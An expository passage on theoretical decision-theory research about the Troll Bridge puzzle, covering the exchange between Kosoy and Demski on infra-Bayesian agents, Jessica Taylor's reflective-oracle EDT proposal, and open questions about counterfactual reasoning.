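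In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other similar paradoxes MIRI had written about. A month later, Demski named Troll Bridge as a reason to keep working on logical inductors as well, because infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic in the sense the puzzle requires. Kosoy asked for an example in which an agent would do badly for that reason.

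Demski had none, and said he didn't mean to call such agents defective. He doubted whether anyone can pose an interesting version of the puzzle for them. The obvious translation, the troll that punishes exploration, fails his test because an optimistic learner gets past it. An infra-Bayesian agent might cross simply because it eventually drops any hypothesis that fails at the bridge. Demski would count that as a success for the agent, but it wouldn't tell him how an agent that does reason logically should think about crossing. Kosoy suggested studying the puzzle with an infra-Bayesian form of logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

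Jessica Taylor, who formerly worked at MIRI, proposed an EDT agent that uses a reflective oracle in place of proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Her version also supplies conditional estimates for actions that have probability zero, so the agent never has to divide zero by zero and doesn't need a chicken rule, the line of code that the Bayesian troll watches for. But if the estimates for an untaken action come from imagining that the agent takes it by accident, a troll that punishes accidental crossings can still make the bridge look deadly. No real computer could run the oracle.

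In 2021 Demski felt that the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, apart from the mathematics, but he had not constructed any of the ways across that he described. Readers later asked whether anyone had tried. One of them offered a theory under which an agent was supposed to cross the bridge, cooperate with a copy of itself and take one box in Newcomb's problem, but then added that the choice in Newcomb's problem depended on the set-up. The theory wasn't fully formalised and didn't explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals. Demski's 2026 essay *Coherent Care* still leaves open what to do about an agent that wrongly fears an action and so never tests it.
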